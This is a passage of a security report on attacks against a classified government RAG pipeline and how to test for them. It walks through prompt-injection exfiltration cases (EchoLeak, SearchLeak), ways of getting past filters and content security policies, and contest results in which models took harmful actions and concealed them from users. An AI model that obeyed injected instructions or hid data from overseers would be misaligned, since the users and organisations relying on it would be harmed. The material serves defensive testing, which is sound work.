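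Xu and colleagues regard this as a general weakness. Newer attacks produce fluent passages that fit the collection, while many defences still rely on poisoned passages looking odd or standing apart from the other results. The problem is worse in a government archive, where genuine documents include misread scans, lists of abbreviations and half-empty forms. These can all have high perplexity, so a filter could discard the real repair schedule and keep a well-written fake.

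Checking retrieved passages for relevance doesn't stop the attack, because planted text is written to be relevant. Zou and colleagues tested CRAG, a version of RAG that assesses retrieved passages before using them, and the attack still succeeded on 78% of the target questions from Natural Questions. Retrieving more passages makes the planted ones a smaller share of the prompt but doesn't remove them. With 50 passages in the prompt, five of them planted, the attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

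Other filters look for instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shield, for example, checks the user's prompt and the retrieved documents for signs of an attack. These filters suit a store of reports, where a sentence addressed to an AI system is suspicious. They miss false evidence that contains no instructions, and they can raise false alarms on operating procedures, which contain legitimate ones.

Comparing claims is a better approach for numbers and dates. RAGShield, another defence in the survey, checks numerical statements across sources and over time. It could flag a memo that moves the Cape Orrin repairs to May when the schedule gives March. The comparison needs a second, independent source, and it can't show by itself whether the new date is a lie or a correction.

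### Isolating passages, and what RobustRAG can guarantee

Isolation keeps one passage from affecting how the model reads the others. If the model reads the contractor's memo and the SECRET report separately, an order in the memo to disregard other documents can't affect how it reads the report. SDAG isolates passages by limiting which parts of the prompt the model can connect while it reads. RobustRAG processes each passage separately and then combines the outputs.

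Combining separate outputs can give a mathematical guarantee. In a simplified version, the model answers the question once from each passage and the software counts votes. Suppose the leading answer has n₁ votes without an attack and the runner-up has n₂. An attacker who replaces m passages can take at most m votes from the leader and add at most m to the rival. The leading answer is therefore safe, whatever the attacker writes, if

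n₁ − n₂ > 2m

Suppose seven of ten passages support March, one supports May and two give no answer. March leads by six votes, so it still wins if any two passages are replaced. Replacing three March passages with ones that support May could produce a tie at four votes each.

The guarantee requires genuine evidence to outweigh planted evidence by a large enough margin. Xu and colleagues list RobustRAG's certified accuracy as 69% to 71% on a multiple-choice question set and 31% to 38% on the open-answer version. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the method can prove that the answer stays correct under a limited number of planted passages. For the remaining questions, the answer may still be correct under attack, but the method can't guarantee it.

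Public question sets suit this method because many web pages repeat the same fact, but a classified store often has only one source for a fact. If a single report gives the repair dates for Cape Orrin, then n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 0, and the formula can't protect the answer against even one replaced passage. Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several documents, such as which stations will be closed at the same time. When an answer rests on one document, the pipeline should flag this, name the document's source, and leave the analyst to check it before anyone changes a patrol.

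## Can the output carry classified text out of the system?

Classified text can leave the system in an answer if the software that displays, saves or forwards the answer also sends data to people who aren't cleared for it. This can happen even when the retriever works correctly and the analyst is entitled to read everything on her screen.

An ordinary web page can leak text through the address of an image. When a browser tries to load an image, it sends the full address to a server, which usually logs it even if the image doesn't exist. If the model has written "Cape Orrin shut 14 to 29 March" into that address, anyone who can read the log learns the dates.

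On an isolated network, the request can't reach a foreign intelligence service's server, but an internal server could receive it. For example, the contractor's firm might run a parts-ordering site on the ministry's network and be able to read the site's log.

### The routes and how to test them

| Route | Who could read the text | Test that shows whether it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The user, and anyone who shares the screen or the saved conversation | Display a canary, then look for it from other accounts on the same machine |
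| Links and images | Whoever runs the server at the address or reads its log | Display an answer that points to a listening machine, and record any request |
| Citations and previews | People who can't open the source but can see its title or first lines | Share an answer that cites a TOP SECRET canary, and open it as the fisheries officer |
| Exports | Anyone with access to the folder, printer or mailbox that receives the file | Export a canary in every format, and search for it from lower accounts |
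| Tool calls | Whoever operates the tool or sees its results | Replace each tool with a dummy that records what it receives |
| Messages to other systems | Recipients and the administrators of those systems | Send a marked answer to a test mailbox at each level |
| Logs and monitoring | Administrators, security staff and suppliers | Search for a canary from every support account |

Even a tool that only looks things up sends text out of the system. If the model searches the web for "Cape Orrin radar outage March", the search company receives the secret in the query. ANSSI recommends limiting or prohibiting automated actions by an AI system that handles uncontrolled input, such as emails or web pages (R27), and advises against automatic critical actions in all cases (R9). If a person has to approve an action, the approval window must show the full text that will leave the system, because an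 analyst who sees only "Create calendar entry?" can't tell that the entry contains a SECRET date.

For most of these tests, the testers should feed a prepared answer straight into the display, export or tool component without using the model, because if the model refused to write a link, they wouldn't learn whether the browser would have loaded it. They should also try every notation the display accepts for links and images, in every program staff use to read answers. With six notations and four programs, that would be 24 short tests.

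### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explained how it worked, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later matched its steps to the controls that failed.

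The email contained an indirect prompt injection, so it had no effect until Copilot retrieved it to answer an employee's question. Because the researchers couldn't see how Copilot searched, they wrote one long email with sections on many office subjects, so that different chunks would match different questions. The injected instructions were for the model to put the most sensitive information in its prompt into a web address.

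| Step | Control | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The instructions read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot retrieves it | Separation of outside messages from internal files | Copilot put both into the same prompt |
| The model writes a link containing the secret | A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed less common ways of writing a link |
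| The browser loads the link as an image | A list of servers from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| The employee reads the answer | A citation that would reveal the email | The email told its reader not to mention it, and the model complied |

The fourth control, a content security policy, did block a direct request to the attacker's server, so the researchers looked for a permitted server that would pass the request on. A SharePoint service did so only if the victim first accepted an invitation, but the Teams service did not require this.

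Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, reports no exploitation and says users don't need to take any action. It doesn't say which controls Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and less common links from incoming external messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep such messages out of some answers. Neither change alone would stop a permitted server from forwarding a request.

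Ravia gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and that a lasting fix would require redesigning AI agents. Aim has a commercial interest in that view because it sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's own severity rating also indicates that the flaw was serious.

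### A similar leak in 2026

*SearchLeak*, published by the security firm Varonis in June 2026, describes a similar attack on the same product. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a ready-made request. Copilot treated the request as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into an image address. Copilot's output filter would have neutralised the image, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it had already requested the image before the filter ran.

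The page's content security policy allowed the image request to go to Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already one of the 29 different entries on the list Ravia published a year earlier. Whatever Microsoft did about the Teams service, another permitted service could still forward requests.

Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too. The company rated it critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Neither score measures the harm to a ministry, which depends on what the victim's account can read.

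OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Varonis found another flaw that let attackers take data through a specially made link, and that Microsoft patched it in August. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than Varonis' own account of SearchLeak.

These cases suggest two additions to the ministry's tests. The testers should record network traffic while an answer is still appearing, because the finished page may show no sign of a leak. They should also ask every permitted server to fetch an address on a machine that logs incoming requests. The request may come from that server instead of the analyst's browser, so they should monitor both.

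Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once because it runs the service. A ministry that runs its own copy of a product on an isolated network has to obtain and install each fix itself, and it remains vulnerable until the fix is installed.

### Closing a route or inspecting what passes through it

Programmer Simon Willison (2025), writing about EchoLeak, argues that such leaks occur whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. He had already seen the pattern in a dozen products. The way to send data out is the easiest of the three to remove. The ministry can't remove the private data, because the pipeline exists to search it, and it can't keep out all hostile text, because it wants to read captured files.

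ANSSI recommends controlling both the system's connections and what passes through them. In R26, it recommends that the operator document and approve every interaction and network flow between the AI system and other resources, and filter, encrypt, authenticate and log the flows. In R25, it recommends filters on users' queries and the system's responses. The filters on responses include one for information defined as sensitive, such as project references, and a limit on length.

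Pattern-matching filters are good at catching text with a fixed form, such as classification markings, codenames, document numbers and coordinates in a standard format. This makes them useful against accidents, such as an analyst exporting a marked paragraph to the wrong folder. They do much worse when the wording changes. A filter that searches for "Cape Orrin" and "radar" will miss "the northern station will be dark for the second half of March". Translating the text, encoding it in other characters or splitting it across several answers can also defeat a filter. Another language model could check for meaning, but the text it checks may contain instructions aimed at it.

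A length limit mainly hinders bulk copying. If each answer is limited to 2,000 characters, an attacker would need at least 20 answers to copy the 40,000-character radar report, but a single answer could reveal the dates "14 to 29 March".

False alarms make filters harder to use. Suppose the ministry's pipeline gives 10,000 answers a day and 20 of them contain something that shouldn't leave the system. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and will miss two leaks. Staff who find that most alarms are false may start to approve flagged answers without reading them.

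To test a filter, the team can take 200 secret facts from the synthetic corpus and write each one five ways: quoted, reworded, translated, encoded and split across answers. It then passes all 1,000 versions directly to the filter, along with 1,000 harmless answers, and reports the catch rate for each form separately, because an average would hide that a filter catches every quotation but misses every translation.

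Removing a route is stronger because it doesn't depend on recognising the secret. If the browser can't load anything from outside the application, how the model disguises the dates doesn't matter. Microsoft (2025) includes "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, meaning rules that give the same result whatever the text contains. But such rules cover only known methods, and SearchLeak appeared 11 months later.

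Reddy and Gujral also expect a strict content security policy to stop an attack like EchoLeak, and monitoring of outgoing text to fail. Their comparison is theoretical. They refer at one point to "our tests", but state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments. EchoLeak itself is stronger evidence, because the policy blocked the attacker's server and failed only because its list of permitted servers included one that forwarded requests. The ministry can therefore permit images only from the application's own server, and check that this server doesn't forward requests to other servers.

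It could go further and show answers as plain text. ANSSI recommends limiting responses to character strings to avoid revealing information about the model, and this would also remove images. The display program must then not turn web addresses into links or load previews of them, as some programs do automatically. Analysts would lose clickable citations, but an answer can give a document number to look up in the records system, which checks their permissions again.

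The ministry can't block every route out of the system, because someone has to read the answers. Protecting classified text on screen therefore depends on the retriever's access checks, and protecting it in exports depends on correct markings.

### How to mark an answer with mixed sources

An answer should carry at least the highest classification of any text that went into the prompt, and every compartment that applied to that text:

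level(answer) = max(level(c₁), …, level(cₙ))

compartments(answer) = compartments(c₁) ∪ … ∪ compartments(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the chunks, and ∪ means the sets are combined. The user's question and the earlier conversation also count if they are in the prompt. The result is a minimum, because a compilation can require a higher level than any of its parts.

Suppose an analyst asks what is happening at Cape Orrin in March. The retriever returns an unclassified public notice that the coast road will close from 14 to 29 March, and a SECRET LANTERN report that the radar station will be out of service on the same dates. The answer could read:

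> **SECRET LANTERN**
>
> (UNCLASSIFIED) The coast road will close from 14 to 29 March.
>
> (SECRET LANTERN) The radar station will be out of service on the same dates.

Marking each sentence helps the analyst reuse the unclassified part. If the model merged the two sentences into "Repairs will close the road and the radar station from 14 to 29 March", the whole sentence would be SECRET LANTERN. Software should set the overall mark from the chunks' labels, because a model can get it wrong or follow a planted instruction to lower it. A person should check the marks on individual sentences before anyone relies on them to release text.

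A model can use a source without citing it, as happened in EchoLeak, so counting only the chunks that the answer cites isn't safe, even though it would produce fewer SECRET answers. Counting every chunk, however, leads to overclassification. If each of six chunks had an independent 10% chance of being SECRET and was otherwise unclassified, 47% of answers (1 − 0.9⁶) would be SECRET, including many that used no SECRET information. An analyst who needs an unclassified answer can start a new conversation and restrict the search to unclassified sources, which keeps SECRET chunks out of the prompt.

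US Executive Order 13526 requires new material, including summaries and paraphrases, to carry its source's markings. The new document must also list its sources if there are several, and identify the person who applied the markings. The order was written for people and doesn't mention AI-generated text. ANSSI's guide doesn't give a rule for marking answers either. The ministry could treat the software's mark as provisional and make the analyst who saves or sends an answer responsible for confirming it.

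Marks also have to survive what people do with an answer:

| Action | How the mark can disappear | Remedy to test |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | The user asks for a shorter version, the retriever returns nothing new, and the software gives the summary its lowest label | Carry the conversation's highest label forward |
| Translation | The model drops the mark or replaces it with another country's | Add the original mark after translation |
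| Copying | The user selects a paragraph but not the banner above it | Put a mark on each paragraph and have the application add it to copied text |
| Export | The file format has no place for the label, or another program discards it | Write the mark into the text and block unsuitable formats |

The team can take 100 answers with known labels and apply all four actions to each, giving 400 results. For each result, a tester checks both whether a reader can see the correct mark and whether software can read it, because a printed page may be marked SECRET while the file's hidden label is CONFIDENTIAL. The ingestion service would probably use the hidden label. Some tests should combine actions, for example by translating a summary and then exporting it, because a mark may survive each action alone but be lost when the actions are combined.

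### Who can read the logs

Palanisamy and colleagues list query logs and generated outputs among the places where a RAG system can leak. People who can read the logs often have no need to know what the documents contain. At the ministry, they may include the help desk, the security monitoring team, database administrators and the supplier's support engineers.

Output filters can leak classified text through their own logs. ANSSI's logging recommendation (R29) includes what these filters do. If a filter blocks a TOP SECRET sentence but logs it in full, everyone with access to the log can read it. Network equipment may also record full web addresses, so an attempt to leak a secret through an image's address can leave the secret in another log even when the connection fails.

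The ministry can keep two logs. An event log would record the user, the time, document numbers, the answer's label and any filter decision, but no text from the exchange. Monitoring staff can use it to notice an account used to read an unusually wide range of documents. Document numbers can be sensitive, so this log also needs protection. A content log would hold the questions, prompts and answers, and would be classified at the highest level of anything in it. Investigators would open it only for a recorded reason and with a second person's approval.

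To test the arrangement, the team asks a question that returns a canary, triggers the output filter with another, and crashes the application while a third is on screen. It then uses each support account to search for all three strings, including in crash reports and any files prepared for the supplier. The investigators' account should find the first two in the content log, because the ministry would need that log to reconstruct a real leak. No other support account should find any of the three.

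## Which attack paths should be tested first?

The ministry's testers should first check whether an ordinary account can retrieve text above its clearance. That attack takes no skill and exposes secrets directly, and the same fault makes several other attacks worse. The next test depends on whether the network is connected to the internet.

It makes sense to rank whole paths, from the attacker's starting access to the final harm, because a flaw may be harmless alone. For example, testers could rate hidden instructions in a memo and a display that loads outside images as low if they reported them separately, but together these flaws would give an outsider the dates when Cape Orrin is shut. A risk analysis by ANSSI and partner agencies also considers the security of whole AI systems, not just the vulnerabilities of individual components.

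### Five criteria

The ministry needs to consider what access an attacker needs, how bad the consequence is, how good the evidence is, how likely someone is to detect the attack, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

There is a published scoring method for access and consequence in Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), which the French AI association wrote with the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber. It gives an attack 1 to 3 points for its effect on each of availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, and averages them. If the fisheries officer reads a TOP SECRET patrol plan, confidentiality scores 3 and the rest score 1:

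impact = (1 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 1.5

This rounds up to 2, or medium. An attack that takes the pipeline offline for a long time and makes its results unreliable is also medium, at (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2. A ministry can't treat these two attacks as equal. Hub France IA warns that the formula doesn't account for any decision to prioritize one security need over another, and asks readers to adapt it. The simplest adaptation is to use the highest of the four scores, which gives the patrol plan a 3.

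The method also averages five scores for technical ease: time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access. A score of 3 is easiest for the attacker. The fisheries officer would get 3 for everything except access, where an internal account scores 2, so his average is 14/5 = 2.8. Someone who steals an index file and decodes it might score 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.6. For a classified collection, access should get more weight than it does in this average, because a foreign intelligence service can supply the time, money and expertise.

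MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a scale of evidence for the techniques in ATLAS, the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak, for example, so that attack counts as demonstrated. The scale is less useful for faults that testers can check directly, such as whether the ministry's search account ignores clearances.

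Detection and reversibility determine how much harm a successful attack causes. If monitoring staff notice an account copying documents, they can stop it partway. If an analyst spots a wrong repair date before anyone changes a patrol, correcting it may undo the harm. But if a foreign service learns the correct date, nobody can undo the disclosure.

### The order for the ministry

No published source ranks the six paths below. The order is a judgement based on the five criteria. A ministry with different folders or connected tools could reasonably choose a different order. "Connected" means that the pipeline's network has some route to the internet.

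| Path | Starting access | Consequence | Evidence | Chance of detection | Can anyone undo the harm? | Rank if connected | Rank if isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval across levels | Normal account | User reads text above their clearance | Feasible, and easy to check directly | Low, because the question looks ordinary | No, though logs may identify the reader | 1 | 1 |
| Planted document combined with an output route | Ability to submit a file | Secrets reach an outsider | Demonstrated | Low | No | 2 | 5 |
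| Takeover of the vector store | Network access to its server | Attacker copies the whole store | Demonstrated | Low to medium | No | 3 | 2 |
| False evidence in an analyst's answer | Ability to submit a file | Wrong decision | Feasible, with high measured rates | Medium if the analyst opens the source | Sometimes, before anyone acts | 4 | 3 |
| Adaptive extraction | Normal account | User copies most of what they may read | Feasible | High if someone watches query volumes | No, but staff can stop it partway | 5 | 4 |
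| Inversion of stolen embeddings | Stolen index or cache | Attacker recovers names and details | Feasible | None during decoding | No | 6 | 6 |

**Retrieval across levels** comes first partly because it determines how much other attacks can expose. A planted instruction can leak only what reaches the prompt, and an extraction program can copy only what its account can retrieve. The test also takes little effort, since a script can run most of it over a weekend.

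On a connected network, **a planted document combined with an output route** is the next path to test because, as EchoLeak showed, the attacker needs neither an account nor the victim's help. This path ranks below retrieval across classification levels because it takes more preparation and each success leaks only what one user's question brought into the prompt.

**Takeover of the vector store** does the most damage of the six, since it exposes every compartment. It ranks third only because even a connected ministry would normally keep its database off the internet, so the attacker first needs a way into the internal network. If the testers can reach the server from outside, they should stop and report that first.

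The contractor can plant **false evidence** as easily as instructions, and this attack doesn't need a way to send data out. It ranks lower because it doesn't disclose a secret and the analyst has a chance to catch it. If software acted on the pipeline's answers automatically, the analyst would lose that chance and the path should rank higher. Undoing the harm may also take longer than deleting one file. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes a fake document placed inside a genuine one so that the model treats the fake as a separate search result. The fake can evade monitoring tools, and nobody can delete it directly because the store has no separate entry for it. At the ministry, a real maintenance memo could contain text that the model treats as a second report from the LANTERN office.

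**Adaptive extraction** takes thousands of queries and gives an attacker nothing above their clearance if the filter works. It could still be very damaging. MITRE's *RAG Databases* notes that the data available through a RAG database can include most of an organisation's internal documents, and the TOP SECRET negotiator is allowed to read 80% of the ministry's test corpus. This path would rank higher if nobody reviewed the logs.

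**Inversion** ranks last because it adds to the harm only when embeddings leak without their text. If the ministry planned to send embeddings to a supplier or store them at a lower classification, it would rank several places higher.

The ranks are for deciding where the testers' time goes if it runs short. They don't justify skipping the last path or postponing a one-hour test on a lower-ranked path.

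### How an isolated network changes the order

Disconnecting the network from the internet blocks many of the routes by which data could leak. A browser can't load an image from an outside server, the model can't put a secret into a web search, and no hosted embedding service receives the documents. The planted document with an output route therefore drops from second to fifth in the testing order, and the paths ranked third to fifth each move up one place.

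A matrix by Ammann and colleagues helps show how far this protection goes. An isolated pipeline has to run its own models, and the matrix lists self-hosting as a remedy for four of the eleven RAG risks: embedding inversion, disclosure during embedding, disclosure during prompting, and exposure of users' prompts. It doesn't list self-hosting as a remedy for leakage from the retriever, membership inference, corrupted knowledge, indirect prompt injection, or jailbreaks delivered through documents, none of which depends on whose computer runs the model.

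Isolation doesn't protect against an insider either. The fisheries officer and the disloyal negotiator are already inside the network, and the negotiator can read answers on the screen and carry notes out of the building. Adaptive extraction therefore ranks above a planted document that needs an output route. To collect a secret from an isolated network, the contractor would need an internal server whose logs he could read, or an analyst who later exported the answer to a less protected network. The testers should try both routes, since staff often have to move finished assessments to other systems.

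False evidence ranks third because documents still come in. The ministry may import partner reports, web pages and captured files through a one-way link or on checked discs. Such a link can stop data from flowing back, but a false repair date causes harm even if no data flows back.

The takeover of the vector store moves up to second because isolation rules out an attack that would otherwise rank higher but leaves the ChromaDB flaw in place. An insider might still exploit the flaw through an internal library of models. Patches may also arrive late. If the ministry imports software every three months and tests it for two weeks before installing it, a fix that just misses one import is installed about 15 weeks later. Meanwhile, an insider can read the public description of the flaw at home. The testers should therefore attack both the version installed on the day of the test and the oldest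 version that could still be running at the end of an update cycle.

A network may be less isolated than its owner believes. A supplier's maintenance laptop or a forgotten remote-support connection could restore the route out. The ministry should use the test order for a connected network until the testers have looked for such links and found none.

### Why the research points elsewhere

Research papers on RAG security have a very different emphasis. Xu and colleagues counted 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers from work published up to 30 April 2026:

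| Where the attack or defence first acts | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text and generation | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of stored knowledge, and protection against it | 16 | 19 |

The paper counts measure what researchers chose to study, so they do not show that poisoning is the largest danger or that almost nobody defends against it. To estimate risk, the ministry would need to know how often attackers try each path, how often they succeed and how much harm follows, and the counts include none of this. Poisoning is convenient to study because anyone can add false passages to a public copy of Wikipedia and measure the effect on the answers. A search account with too many permissions is an ordinary mistake in one organisation's configuration, so it gives researchers little to publish.

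The survey's scope also affects the result, because the two paths at the top of the isolated ranking barely appear in the counts. A general flaw that lets someone take over a database server is out of scope. Xu and colleagues describe the extraction papers as work on membership inference, targeted extraction and bulk extraction, none of which is about a retriever that ignores clearances.

The totals also depend on counting each paper only once, at the first point where its attack acts. Five of the attacks in the poisoning row, including *ConfusedPilot* and the blocker documents, also work by exploiting retrieved text. Counting them under that category instead would change the 42 to 37 and the 1 to 6. The experts who made the final selection kept only 132 of 552 eligible papers, then added three more. Xu and colleagues present the totals as broad patterns, not exact measurements of the field.

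Only four papers cover defences, and two of those only describe how to trace a bad answer back to the responsible passage after the event. Stores may still be protected, because restricting who can write to a folder is standard practice and needs no RAG paper. But the shortage suggests that the ministry will find few tested remedies if planted documents get through. Although the poisoning tests aren't first in the ranking, starting them early would give developers time to work on a repair.

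### OWASP, MITRE and government guidance

The current *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in August (OWASP, 2026), lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), supply-chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of output.

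The 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 is the first edition to check practitioners' votes against incidents. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639. Votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger, or if victims rarely recorded such attacks as software vulnerabilities.

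Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh. This supports taking false answers seriously at the ministry, although it is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) lists hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes, and none of those needs an attacker.

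The OWASP list ranks types of weakness, so the steps of one attack path can be far apart on it. An attack like EchoLeak starts with prompt injection, which is ranked first, and ends with a display program automatically fetching an outside address, a weakness that Invicti reports is now part of the tenth entry. A ministry that worked down the list could spend weeks on the injection before looking at the display program, which is easier to fix. It would do better to follow OWASP's own advice, which is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what happens then. Excessive agency, ranked third, matters much less for a pipeline that only displays text than for one that can send messages or change files.

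MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes techniques and the evidence for them, so it is more useful for building an attack path than for ranking one. It separates *Retrieval Content Crafting*, writing text that will be retrieved and influence a user, from *RAG Poisoning*, getting malicious content into the indexed data. The testers can combine the two to describe the contractor's attack. A copy of the catalogue on PromptRiskDB rates RAG poisoning as demonstrated and cites a 2024 exercise in which PromptArmor showed how to extract private data from Slack's AI assistant. The rating may differ in the current ATLAS release, 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026).

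MITRE's work on imitating attacks gives a better idea of its priorities. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that its first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets users change the model, so once MITRE releases the code, a ministry could rerun the same attack after each model update.

Government guidance puts more weight on architecture and process. Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* reports that the joint analysis, whose signatories include Britain, Germany and Canada, emphasises risk assessments, supply-chain mapping and continuous monitoring. ANSSI's guide has 35 recommendations, grouped mainly by project phase, and doesn't rank attack paths. It supports early work on permissions, connections and software updates, which the isolated ranking also puts first. But ANSSI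 limits the guide to architecture and leaves out security problems related to data quality. A ministry that based its test plan only on the guide could miss a false repair date in a properly signed memo, even after checking every account and connection.

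## What test result should permit ingestion?

The authorising official should permit ingestion only if the access rules made no wrong decisions during the test and other attacks rarely worked for testers who knew the defences and adapted to them. Access rules must meet the stricter standard because testers can check every case. Nobody can list every question and hidden instruction that a language model might receive, so testers can only sample its behaviour.

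### Checking every case

If the decision depends only on the account and the chunk's label, the 108 pairs in the ministry's retrieval grid cover every case. A script can also apply the rule to all 9,000 documents for each account, which makes 108,000 decisions and catches any document that lost its label on the way in.

One wrong decision fails the test, even though the rule would still be 99.999% accurate, because a bug that releases one TOP SECRET patrol plan will probably release others like it.

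The check is complete only if the rule is that simple. If a language model helps decide who may read a document, its decision can change with the wording of the question, so 108 correct answers are only a sample. A cache or an outdated membership list can also give the wrong person access even when the rule is correct, so those need their own tests.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the testers plant 300 documents with hidden instructions and the model follows none of them. The true success rate could be zero, or it could be low enough for 300 attempts to miss. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

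p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

A 1% attack success rate understates the risk because an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

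| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The official therefore has to ask how many attempts an attacker would get before somebody noticed. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of any success, the testers need about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker gets. If the attacker gets 100 attempts, the testers need about 5,800 clean ones. If a reviewer would spot an attack by the fifth document in the contractor's folder, about 290 would be enough. Limiting the attacker's attempts can take much less work than running a longer test.

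If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the testers then repair the flaw it exploited, they can't report the other 299 attempts as a test with no successes, because the repaired pipeline is a different system and needs a new count.

### Why real attackers do better than the formula

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that they resemble what an attacker would do. Tests often break the first assumption by repeating the same wording. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 wordings tried ten times each. A common correction for repeated measurements is:

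effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats and ρ is how closely repeats of one wording agree, from 0 (no more than different wordings do) to 1 (always the same result). With ρ at 0.5, the 300 attempts provide as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Adding new wordings is therefore more useful than adding repeats.

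Pooling results can also hide a pair with a higher leak rate. If 30,000 queries spread evenly over the 60 forbidden pairs produce no leak, the pooled bound is 0.01%, but the bound for each pair is 0.6% because only 500 queries test it.

The second assumption is harder to defend, because attackers learn from failures and reuse what works. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant with 461,640 submissions. The hardest level resembled an attack on a RAG pipeline. The attacker's email had to appear in the results of a search about a budget, get past the defences, and make the assistant send out a profit figure from another email.

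Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the contest's first phase succeeded, but between 17% and 60% of the teams that tried the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini eventually solved it, depending on the defence. The official should give more weight to the second figure, because a foreign intelligence service can make repeated attempts, as the teams did. Teams that beat the strongest single detector, a language model asked to spot injections, needed 506 submissions on average before their first success. Many needed far fewer and some needed thousands, so a ministry test that stopped at 300 could easily have missed an attack that a patient team found.

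A model with a low average attack success rate can also be weak on particular tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, did not mention it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still got Opus to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. At a 0.5% success rate, a test of 300 independent attempts would find no successful attacks 22% of the time.

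Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The ministry's contractor would know less. But the participants divided their effort unevenly between models and tasks, and a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on one model or task.

An earlier contest, held in 2025, drew about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. When its organisers replayed the attacks that had worked, most models broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 queries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports that instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed into the chat. A ministry that tests mainly through the chat window would therefore mostly be testing attacks that are easier to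 defend against.

### Defences before and after the attacker adapts

Almost any defence can look good when tested against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

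In their search attack, a language model wrote hostile text, the program ran it against the defended system, and a second model scored how close it came to succeeding. The first model then used the responses and scores to write better versions, repeating the process up to a limit of 800 queries. The table shows some results on simulated office tasks. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini still completed with the defence on.

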